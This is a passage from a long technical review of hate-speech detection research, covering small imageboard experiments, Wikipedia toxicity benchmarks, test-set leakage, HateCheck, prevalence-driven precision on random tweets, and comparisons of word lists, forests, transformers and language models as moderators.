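The advantage of learned features is clearest on the film reviews. The forest lacked good seed words for them, while the CNN came within half a point of Kim's result using vectors from 4chan instead of Google News. The 4chan vectors covered 17,121 of the 18,765 distinct words in the reviews, slightly more than the Google vectors, so a large collection of forum posts can be a good source of vectors even for quite different text.

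Potapova and Gordeev suggest that the forest may have beaten the CNN in English because distances to insults suit the task, because they chose the features well, or because treating a whole message as one sentence harmed the CNN. They also mention overfitting, but a forest that overfitted its training messages should do worse on separate test messages. Overfitting by the CNN is more likely, since it had only about 900 messages per language to learn from.

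They expected the forest to do worse on a larger collection, which would contain more kinds of aggression expressed in different words, and concluded that neural networks were more promising. The Russian result and the film reviews support this view, although neither was a test on a larger collection of aggressive messages.

The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the two methods probably differed in their word vectors as well as their classifiers. The forest's scores are identical to those in Gordeev's separate article, where he had trained the vectors on different numbers of messages. If each language had only about 100 test messages, a gap of seven points is about seven messages, and chance could explain part of it.

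Adding parts of speech to the word network did not help. The English score hardly changed, and the Russian one fell by about two points. Strangely, a network given only parts of speech supposedly classified 80.9% of film reviews correctly, even though it cannot distinguish "You are a muppet" from "You are a genius". Half of those reviews are positive, so guessing would get about half right, and Kim's network with random vectors got only 76.1% right from the words themselves. Information about the words may have reached the parts-of-speech network by mistake. On 4chan, if about 81% of the test messages had the same label, all three networks might have been giving that label to nearly every message.

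The size of the corpus is unclear too. Their text describes about 1,000 labelled messages in each language, but their table of corpora lists 19,732 English sentences averaging 19 words and 5,101 Russian sentences averaging 13. A thousand messages cannot plausibly contain nearly 20,000 sentences of that length. The English figure may be a count of words, since 1,027 messages (the number in Gordeev's article) of 19 words each would contain 19,513. This explanation doesn't work for Russian, because 5,101 words would make only about 390 messages of 13 words each.

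This matters for the test, which used a tenth of the data. If that was 100 messages, each one counts for a percentage point, so scores of 81.17% and 81.22% are possible only as averages over several runs. If it was about 2,000 sentences, the two scores could differ by the classification of one sentence.

Potapova and Gordeev also call the vocabulary of imageboards primitive because their English corpus had 3,765 different words, compared with 18,765 in the film reviews, but this difference may be due to corpus size. The reviews contain more than 200,000 words in total. If the imageboard corpus contains only about 20,000, its vocabulary would be much smaller even if its writers were just as inventive.

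### Larger tests on Wikipedia comments

In December 2017 Jigsaw released 223,549 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, for a Kaggle competition. People had marked each comment with whichever of six labels applied, such as toxic, insult and threat, and about 10% of the comments had at least one.

Georgakopoulos, Vrahatis and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Toxic Comment Classification*, merged the six labels into one and randomly removed harmless comments until toxic comments made up half of the dataset. They trained on 80% of this balanced set, tested on the rest, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new random selections. Their CNNs had 128 filters each for widths of three, four and five words. The four other methods used weighted word counts, which ignore word order.

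| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CNN, fixed word2vec vectors | 91.2% |
| CNN, random vectors adjusted in training | 89.5% |
| Support vector machine | 81.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 80.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 71.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 69.7% |

The 20 repetitions make these averages far more reliable than a single test on 100 messages. However, the other methods were at a disadvantage because they ran mostly on default settings and with a reduced vocabulary. To keep the word counts manageable, Georgakopoulos and colleagues dropped every word missing from more than 99% of the comments. This removed many insults, which are some of the best evidence of toxicity.

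The balanced test set makes the CNNs look more precise than they would be on Wikipedia. The better CNN found about 91% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 8.3% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 comments were toxic, it would flag about 91 toxic comments and 75 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 55%, compared with 92% on the balanced set.

The CNN's advantage nearly disappeared against stronger classifiers. Van Aken and colleagues used the full, unbalanced dataset to compare a CNN with logistic regression trained on short sequences of characters. Both had an F1 of 0.776, averaged over the labels. With a different set of word vectors, the CNN scored only 0.748. The best single method, at 0.783, was a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and carries information forward, so it can in principle connect distant words.

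Pavlopoulos and colleagues got a similar ranking on an earlier set of Wikipedia comments, using about 96,000 for training. The ROC-AUC was 0.984 for a recurrent network, 0.979 for the CNN and 0.971 for logistic regression on characters. A classifier that used only the average of a comment's word vectors scored 0.946. Even a word list did fairly well, at 0.940. It was built by measuring how often each word in the training comments appeared in toxic ones, and it scored a new comment by its worst word. Transformers have since replaced CNNs in most new detectors, so these margins are mainly of historical interest.

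The CNN's advantage over averaging disappeared on comments from a Greek sports site, where the task was to predict whether moderators had rejected a comment. With 100,000 training comments, the CNN had a ROC-AUC of 0.713 and the averaged vectors 0.738. With 1.45 million, the CNN did slightly better, at 0.774 against 0.769. All the methods did worse on the Greek comments than on the Wikipedia ones, perhaps partly because the moderators sometimes had instructions to be stricter, for example during violent events. A CNN may need far more examples when the labels are harder to predict from the text.

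## Testing a detector

Gordeev tested his random forest on a tenth of his labelled messages, about 103 in English and 131 in Russian. A different tenth would have given different scores, and with so few messages the difference could be large. Scores can also be too high for reasons that more messages would not fix, such as a test set that contains near-copies of the training messages or a much higher proportion of abuse than a real site.

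### What a hundred messages can show

A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a sample measures accuracy. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the detector's true accuracy. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct decisions, n is the number of test messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applied to the forest and to the CNN that Potapova and Gordeev compared it with, the formula gives:

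| Test set | Classifier | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 103 messages | Random forest | 88.40% | 81% to 93% |
| English, 103 messages | CNN | 81.39% | 73% to 88% |
| Russian, 131 messages | Random forest | 59.13% | 51% to 67% |
| Russian, 131 messages | CNN | 66.68% | 58% to 74% |

The published scores may be averages over several runs, because no whole number of messages out of 103 gives 88.40%, and none out of 131 gives 59.13%. If those runs used different tenths of the data, the true intervals are narrower than these.

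Two intervals can overlap even when one classifier is reliably better, so the difference between the classifiers needs its own interval. If each classifier had a separate test set, the forest's English lead of 7.0 points would have an interval from −2.7 to 16.7, and the CNN's Russian lead of 7.6 points would have one from −4.1 to 19.2. Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain either lead.

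Potapova and Gordeev don't publish their classifiers' individual decisions, so neither the forest's lead in English nor the CNN's lead in Russian is established. If both classifiers labelled the same messages, the comparison depends only on the messages that exactly one of them got right. In English, the forest got about twelve messages wrong, about seven fewer than the CNN. That lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the CNN got no more than one of those twelve right. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, the CNN would have got about ten of them right. In Russian, the CNN got roughly 44 messages wrong, and its lead would be significant only if the forest got no more than five of those right. With unrelated errors, the forest would have got about 26 right.

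Cross-validation could have given a much more precise estimate of accuracy from the same labels. It repeats the training ten times and holds out a different tenth of the messages each time, so every message is tested once. An accuracy of 88.4% on all 1,027 English messages would have a confidence interval of about 86% to 90%.

The scores also lack a baseline, because neither Gordeev's paper nor Potapova and Gordeev's reports what share of the labelled messages was aggressive. If the share in the 4chan test set was as low as in their 2015 sample from 2ch.hk, a program that flagged nothing would score within a point of the random forest. The test set was probably more balanced, because they seem to have removed neutral messages. If so, the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag the neutral messages on a live forum.

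### Test messages that the program has already seen

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two neural classifiers with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both used a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as sexist, racist or neither. Arango and colleagues could still download 14,949 of the tweets, 4,839 of them labelled sexist or racist. They reproduced both scores with the original code, then found a mistake in each experiment.

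Badjatiya and colleagues trained word embeddings on the labelled tweets, then trained a classifier on the average embedding of each tweet. They excluded the test tweets only from the second step, so the embeddings already reflected the test labels. Agrawal and Awekar put three copies of each hateful tweet in the data to balance the labels before splitting it into training and test sets. Many test tweets therefore had an identical copy in the training set.

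In Arango and colleagues' example, where 15% of the data is held out, a program that only memorised its training tweets could find about 98% of the hateful test tweets. This is the chance, 1 − 0.15², that at least one of the other two copies of a hateful test tweet is in the training set. Arango and colleagues underestimate the problem by giving the figure as 38%, which is the chance that copies of a given tweet end up on both sides of the split.

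The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over the labels, before and after Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes. The last two rows are for harder tests, in which they merged "sexist" and "racist" into one label.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Mistake corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
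| Tweets from another dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The third row is so low because two people wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that only recognised these two writers, and treated everyone else's tweets as harmless, would reach an F1 of 87%. When the test set contained only new authors, the classifiers found 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. This test is harsh because a single user wrote about 96% of the racist tweets, so either the training set or the test set contains almost no racism. But it is closer to real use, where most abuse comes from people who are not in the training data.

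Arango and colleagues then built a better training set by allowing at most 250 tweets per user for each label and adding hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. On the other dataset, F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 for one method and from 22 to 62 for the other, although the new training set was only half as large. However, about 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that labeled every tweet hateful would have an F1 of 59. Spreading the data over more authors helped, but F1 averaged over both labels rose by only 4 and 7 points, to 52 and 54, which is still too low for a good detector.

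Imageboard posts are anonymous, so researchers can't easily split the training and test sets by author. They can instead put each whole thread in one set or the other, which at least keeps most of one person's replies in a conversation together.

### Shared topics, shared keywords and repeated tuning

Test messages may also cover the same topics as the training messages. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. A classifier that learned these associations would do well on a test set from the same collection but badly on a sports forum.

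Keyword sampling has a similar effect. If researchers collect all their test messages by searching for one list of words, they cannot measure how often the detector misses hate that uses other words. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a model tested on new Facebook posts labelled by people familiar with the local context. The model flagged harmless posts that contained typical hate terms and missed hateful posts without them.

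The organisers of HASOC, a hate speech detection competition, tried to rely less on keywords when collecting tweets. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) explains that they downloaded an archive of tweets from May 2019 and used a classifier to pick likely candidates for labelling. But they had trained that classifier on earlier datasets, including their own from 2019, which they had collected with keywords and hashtags, so some of the old bias probably carried over.

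Developers can also fit a detector to its test set by trying many versions and reporting the best score. Suppose 20 versions are each right 80% of the time in the long run. On 103 test messages, each version's score would typically be about four points too high or too low by chance. If these chance errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. In practice, the versions would misclassify many of the same messages, so the gain would be smaller, though still entirely due to chance.

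Developers usually guard against this by choosing between versions on a third set of labelled messages, the validation set, and using the test set only once, at the end. Potapova and Gordeev held out only one set, a tenth of their messages. They tried several networks for parts of speech, and write that one reached 76% after five passes through the training data and soon began to overfit. They apparently used the same messages to choose a network and to report its score.

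### Written tests for particular mistakes

A single score does not show which kinds of message a detector gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote short English messages that each test one ability. They chose the abilities after reading earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees had seen moderation systems remove posts that quoted hate speech to criticise it.

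HateCheck has 3,728 messages in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful messages, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Most of the messages come from templates, into which the researchers inserted the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked each message, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the rest, along with other messages from the same templates. They also left out jokes, because people disagree too much about which ones are hateful.

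The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on some of the tests. Röttger and colleagues trained BERT on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. For Perspective, they counted a message as hateful if its score for attacks on someone's identity was 50% or more.

| Test | Example | Hateful? | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike | "I hate [group]." | Yes | 88.6 | 98.6 |
| Slur used as an insult | "You are just a [slur] to me." | Yes | 60.4 | 66.0 |
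| Slur reclaimed by the group | A friendly use among members | No | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | No | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted to criticise it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | No | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | No | 20.6 | 84.1 |
| Added spaces | "I want to k i l l all [group]." | Yes | 43.9 | 74.0 |
| Missing letters | "[group] are a cancr." | Yes | 59.3 | 74.3 |

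Both detectors recognised open hate but were wrong about most of the negated and quoted examples. BERT also flagged most neutral mentions of a group. Its accuracy over all the tests was 63.2%, lower than the 68.8% a program would get by flagging every message. Its F1 averaged over the two labels had been 70.8 on ordinary held-out tweets, which did not reveal these faults.

The test results are most informative when compared in pairs. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, classified 96.2% of the negated examples correctly, far more than Perspective. But it detected only 9% of all hateful messages, so it did well on the negated examples mainly because it rarely flagged anything.

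Because the templates differ only in the name of the group, HateCheck can also show whether a detector protects some groups less than others. BERT correctly classified 34.9% of the template messages about women and between 69% and 74% of those about each of the other groups. Perspective correctly classified about 80% for every group. Developers still often skip such checks. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, only 35.7% of which fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

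A good result on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a bad one. A detector that fails on negation has a definite fault, but one that passes may still fail on longer, messier or more indirect messages. The tests also provide less evidence than the number of examples suggests, since many differ only in the name of a group. Röttger and colleagues recommend using the tests to supplement real messages, not replace them. Researchers still use HateCheck. *HateXScore* (2026), for example, includes it among the six datasets it uses with seven language models.

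*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 messages in all. Native speakers adapted the English examples instead of translating them word for word. The new set left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of these languages, and added spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, including one that replaces Chinese characters with others that sound the same.

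The researchers ran the tests on a multilingual transformer they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. In Spanish, its F1 was 84.7 on held-out tweets but only 69.5 on the written tests. Its highest F1 on the written tests was 71.5 in Mandarin, although its labelled training data contained no Mandarin, and its lowest was 58.1 in Hindi. It misclassified most negated examples in every language, getting between 10% (Hindi) and 44% (Mandarin) of them right.

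There is no Russian version. Someone testing a detector for 2ch.hk could write one that covers cases that are hard to classify on that forum, such as obscenity used as filler, or "школьник" ("schoolboy") used both as an insult and as an ordinary word.

### Why rare hate lowers precision

HateCheck consists mostly of hateful messages, while on a real site nearly all messages are harmless. This difference alone can ruin a detector's precision. Suppose a detector finds 90% of hateful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If h is the share of messages that are hateful, then:

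precision = 0.90 × h / (0.90 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h))

| Share of messages that are hateful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.7% | 11% |

The detector distinguishes hateful from harmless messages equally well in every row. If 0.7% of messages are hateful, a site with 100,000 messages has 700 hateful ones, and the detector finds 630 of them. It also flags 4,965 of the 99,300 harmless messages, so only 630 of its 5,595 flags are right. For half of its flags to be right, it could flag no more than 0.63% of harmless messages, about an eighth of its current rate.

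Researchers who used the flags to estimate how common hate is would report 5.6%, eight times the true figure. The flags could still save a moderator a lot of time, because the flagged 5.6% of messages contain 90% of the hate.

### A test on a day of Twitter

The 0.7% figure comes from Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*. They started with all the tweets posted in 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mainly in English, for a total of 240,000.

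Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines. They first practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7. In the final labelling, all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets were neutral, so this figure is a poor measure of agreement on the hateful ones. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

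Tonneau and colleagues then tested detectors publicly available in August 2024. They included up to five of the most downloaded classifiers for each language or country, Perspective's score for identity attacks, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. To compare the results with ordinary evaluations, they ran the same detectors on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. The mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

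They conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice. This is right for someone who wants to run a detector on Twitter, because average precision on random tweets reflects how many false flags it would raise there. But the gap doesn't fairly measure how much worse the detectors are at recognising hate in real tweets. Random scores would get an average precision of about 70% on HateCheck but only 0.7% on the random tweets, because hateful messages are much rarer there. A score of 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore only about a quarter above chance, while 9.4% on the random tweets is about 13 times chance. Much of the fall would occur even if the detectors separated hateful from harmless messages equally well in both datasets.

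The best detector's average precision varied widely between languages and countries:

| Language or country | Average precision of the best detector | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 34.1% | ± 6.2 |
| German | 19.3% | ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | ± 6.9 |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 10.2% | ± 5.6 |
| English | 10.1% | ± 3.5 |
| Turkish | 6.5% | ± 3.8 |
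| India | 42.9% | ± 5.8 |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | ± 1.3 |
| United States | 12.3% | ± 3.4 |
| Kenya | 9.1% | ± 6.1 |

The mean was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three. English did no better than Arabic or Indonesian, which is surprising because most datasets and detectors are in English. Prevalence probably explains part of this too, since only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% of the German and 1.7% of the Indian ones. It can't explain everything, because a detector built for Nigeria reached 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, of which only 0.3% were hateful. Perspective reached 8.6% on the same tweets.

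Perspective was the best detector in every language tested except German, and Turkish was the only one it did not officially support. The worst failure was an Indonesian classifier whose average precision fell from 90.2% on academic datasets to 3.5% on random tweets.

### Why the detectors failed

Offensive language was a major cause of false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 highest-scoring tweets for each language and country and found that, on average, 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Davidson and colleagues described the same confusion in 2017, but it is a bigger problem in a random sample, where offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones.

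Many of the neutral tweets with high scores mentioned hate without expressing it. One asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". HateCheck's quotation tests cover this kind of mistake, so they reflect a real problem. Even the annotators could not tell whether some of the other tweets, usually replies, were hateful without the rest of the conversation.

The detectors often missed hatred of political groups, which was among the most common kinds on Twitter and made up 66% of hateful tweets in German. Academic datasets contain relatively little of it. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups covered by existing datasets with the groups people actually attacked in each language or country. The best detector did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled messages had no significant relationship with performance.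 This suggests that collecting the right kinds of examples matters more than collecting many. However, the comparison has only 12 data points, and the English and American results rest on the same datasets.

The result also depends on the decision to count political groups as targets of hate speech. The study gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet, but if a classifier were trained under a definition that leaves out political belief, letting the tweet pass would be correct under that definition.

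### How much people would have to read

Since most flags are wrong, Tonneau and colleagues also considered a system in which the detector only selects tweets and people decide what to remove. The share of all tweets that people must read is:

share to read = recall × prevalence / precision

Moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful. By reading 10%, they would find 70% to 90% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. If they read just 1%, they would find 20% to 40% in most cases.

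Reading ten per cent of tweets means reading a manageable 19,300 a day for Kenya, but 5.1 million for English. Platforms may need to read fewer than this, because they have private detectors, users' reports, and information about the writer and the conversation, none of which Tonneau and colleagues had.

The study is also limited to text from one platform on one day, and an election or a war could change both the amount of hate and its targets. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so the results for Kenya are very uncertain.

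The results for language models are also out of date. The Llama and Aya models tested were small even for 2024, and the researchers used only one prompt to classify tweets as hateful or not. They ran each model three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This allows only four scores, so thousands of tweets must have tied, which makes it hard to rank the most hateful ones first.

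### A larger test with a newer model

The same team addressed some of these problems in a larger study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). They labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day, languages and countries. For each language or country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in a sample that favoured those quickly attracting likes, replies and reposts. They followed Twitter's policy, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender but not by politics. Under this narrower definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages. If hateful tweets are this rare, the detector in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of only 5%.

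Even with political hate left out, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, and the detectors again did particularly badly in the non-European languages. GPT-5.1, a much stronger language model than those in the 2024 test, found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this result may not hold for the best current ones.

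Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. If people often disagree about which tweets are hateful, no detector can match the labels perfectly.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. On average, half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. About one in 22 of those top tweets would be hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues therefore estimated how many moderators it would take to review the top of the ranking. They assumed that three moderators would judge each tweet, each reviewing 100 tweets an hour. At that rate, reviewing the 5.1 million English tweets a day from the 2024 estimate would take about 19,000 moderators working eight hours every day.

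Their own estimate for English is far lower, at about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, which would pay for roughly 1,100 moderators at the assumed wage of $20 an hour. It is lower because the moderators would aim to prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets (likes, replies and reposts) rather than find 80% of the tweets themselves. Many tweets get little or no engagement, so moderators can ignore them with almost no effect on this measure. Measuring engagement is more sensible than counting tweets if the goal is to limit how many people see hate.

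The estimate is probably too optimistic, for a reason similar to the data leakage in the older experiments. The simulation ranks tweets partly by the engagement they received in their first ten minutes, then uses that same engagement to measure how much harm the moderators prevented. On a live site, that engagement would already have happened by the time the moderators saw the ranking. A fairer test would rank the tweets by their first ten minutes and count only later engagement.

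## Choosing among word lists, forests, neural networks and large language models

Tonneau and colleagues found no detector accurate enough to remove hateful tweets on its own, so a site has to choose an affordable method that does a limited job well.

### What the choice depends on

The choice depends most on whether a site has labelled messages, because forests and neural networks cannot learn without them. A site that has none can use a word list or give its written rules to a large language model. A word list suits a ban on particular words, such as iichan.hk's, better than a ban on insults, because Meta's lists found most profanity but did much worse on other abuse.

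Message volume limits how much computing a site can use on each message. On a site with ten million comments a day, every extra tenth of a second of processing per comment keeps about 12 more processor cores busy.

Some sites also have to explain their decisions, which is easy with word lists. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so a moderator can see which words raised the score. The averaged votes of a hundred trees are much harder to trace, and so is the output of a neural network.

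Finally, a method that only counts words will do badly where most of the abuse is sarcastic or depends on the conversation.

### Word counts against transformers

Many classical classifiers use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a message by a weight that shrinks as more messages contain the word. A rare word like "muppet" therefore counts for much more than "the".

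*Feature Engineering in the Transformer Era* (2025) compares ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, with three classifiers that use TF-IDF. The data were 40,000 comments released by Jigsaw, 14.3% of them toxic. One of the three, LightGBM, uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In a second experiment, all four classifiers also received eight facts about each comment, such as its number of likes. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

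| Classifier | Text only | Text and facts about the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.778 | 0.977 |
| Random forest | 0.755 | 0.976 |
| LightGBM | 0.785 | 0.980 |
| ALBERT | 0.935 | 0.979 |

The study tuned all four models on separate validation comments, so poor tuning of the other three does not explain ALBERT's lead on text alone. But the classical classifiers used only whole words and word pairs. A stronger baseline was available, since logistic regression on short character sequences had reached 0.971 on an earlier set of Wikipedia comments.

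ALBERT's lead is also limited to ranking. At the thresholds used, logistic regression was about 88% accurate and ALBERT about 83%, which is below the 85.7% accuracy of flagging nothing.

The second column is much less trustworthy, because some of the added facts could reveal the toxicity label. One is a rating that the study attributes to moderators, who may have judged the comment for the same faults as the labellers. Another is the number of people who labelled the comment for toxicity, which would not exist on a live site. The study acknowledges that reactions such as "disagree" arrive only after people have read a comment, and recommends the method for cleaning up existing threads. But it doesn't repeat the experiment without the rating, so it doesn't show that reactions alone would close the gap. ALBERT missed a comment ending in "Tosser" when it had only the text, but caught it when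 given the extra facts, probably without learning anything about the word.

*Extended LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) compares BERT and XGBoost, another gradient-boosting program, with a new recurrent network on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The new network measures the cosine similarity between each word's vector and a "toxic" vector, and weakens less similar words. The toxic vector starts as the centre of 1,000 toxic comments and works like a seed word that training adjusts.

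The headline scores are macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for each label. They do not match the scores that Mohammad gives for the six labels separately:

| Classifier | Reported macro F1 | Average of the six label scores | Time per comment on a processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.789 | 0.472 | 0.8 ms |
| XGBoost | 0.834 | 0.593 | 3.5 ms |
| BERT | 0.812 | 0.642 | 520 ms |
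| Older recurrent network | 0.858 | 0.753 | 12 ms |
| New recurrent network | 0.881 | 0.787 | 48 ms |

The new network's highest score on any label is 0.88, so its average cannot be 0.881. Recalculating the averages also puts BERT ahead of XGBoost.

BERT was also at a disadvantage. It had one pass through the training data, while the new network had up to 60. Mohammad gives BERT's learning rate as 0.02, about a thousand times the usual value, though this may be a misprint. The new network also takes BERT's output as part of its input, so its reported time of 48 milliseconds apparently leaves out the slowest step. The stated training, validation and test sets add up to 175,527 comments, but the dataset has only 159,571. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a small recurrent network beats a well-trained transformer.

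The times for the simpler methods are more useful. At ten million comments a day, logistic regression would need about a tenth of a processor core, and BERT, at 520 milliseconds per comment, would need about 60 cores. Mohammad gives 570 cores for BERT, which contradicts that time. A graphics processor cut BERT's time to 45 milliseconds.

Whether BERT's extra accuracy is worth the extra computation depends on the messages. In *Comparison between Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches*, Bonetti, Martínez-Sober and colleagues (2023) found almost no gap between classical models and BERTweet, a transformer trained on tweets. On about 100,000 tweets from nine merged datasets, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.907, a random forest 0.901 and BERTweet 0.914. Some of those datasets were collected through keyword searches, which favour abuse that a word count can find.

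The random forest did slightly worse than logistic regression on text in both this study and the one with 40,000 comments. Gordeev's forest had about a dozen features, whereas TF-IDF produces thousands, most of them zero for any given message. Forests seem a poor first choice for such data. None of these newer comparisons includes a CNN, so none repeats the earlier comparison of a forest and a CNN on imageboard messages.

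### Embeddings with a small classifier

A common compromise is to combine a large pretrained model with a small classifier. The large model converts each message into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, which the small classifier uses to classify the message. Developers leave the large model unchanged and train only the classifier on their labelled messages.

This is a later version of Gordeev's method, in which a forest also worked on numbers computed from vectors. Gordeev used one fixed vector per word and relied on distances to seed insults. The newer models compute one vector from all the words together, so "You are a muppet" and "I am not a muppet" can get different vectors. The classifier learns from the labels which directions in the embedding go with abuse, so nobody has to choose seeds. However, the features no longer have names. Gordeev could report the weight of the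 closest word to the seeds, but a moderator can't interpret the 417th number of an embedding.

Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, tested six embedding models in three languages. Each embedding had 768 or 1,024 numbers, and they also tried compressing it to 32. They classified the embeddings with CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program, because it had done better than a random forest. The table gives the results for the best model in each language.

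| Language | Messages | Hateful or toxic | Accuracy, full embedding | Accuracy, 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 14,687 | 49.2% | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| Russian | 163,187 | 19.3% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| English | 360,493 | 27.0% | 76.9% | 76.7% |

Compression reduces accuracy very little, which helps a site that stores embeddings for millions of messages. Vaičiukynas and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector was equally accurate on toxic and harmless messages. At that threshold, about 74% of the Russian flags would be right, but only about 55% of the English ones. The English result may be weaker because the data merge many collections with different definitions of hate. The Russian data come mostly from ok.ru, so the 92.2% cannot be compared with Gordeev's 59% on 2ch.hk.

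The comparison among the six embedding models is fair because all used the same classifier and test messages. The classifier's only input was text, so no added information could give away the label. But the comparison includes no TF-IDF baseline, transformer trained for the task or large language model, so although it shows that the hybrid works, it doesn't show whether the hybrid works better than these alternatives.

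Vaičiukynas and colleagues also trained a detector on hateful messages alone, to see whether a site could train one without harmless examples. Its best accuracy on Russian messages was 80.9%, about the same as a program that flags nothing.

The hybrid is not especially fast, because every new message has to pass through one of the six models, most of which have more than 500 million parameters, about five times as many as BERT. It saves computation when the rules change, because developers can relabel the old messages and retrain the small classifier without running the large model on them again.

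### Large language models as moderators

Early results for language models were mixed. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarizes a test in which models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation detected toxic comments with 70% to 73% accuracy, well above Perspective's.

The best recent evidence comes from *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna a definition of hate speech, a message and a choice of labels, with no labelled examples. They also tested "decision models", which can only pick from the answers offered and do not write text. TypeSafe's Jev was the strongest of these on average. For comparison, they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three of the four datasets, after removing training messages that closely resembled test messages. The table gives macro F1.

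| Dataset | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Jev | DistilBERT, trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written to fool detectors | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.803 |
| YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab posts) | 0.776 | 0.677 | 0.738 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| HateCheck | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.960 | No training set |

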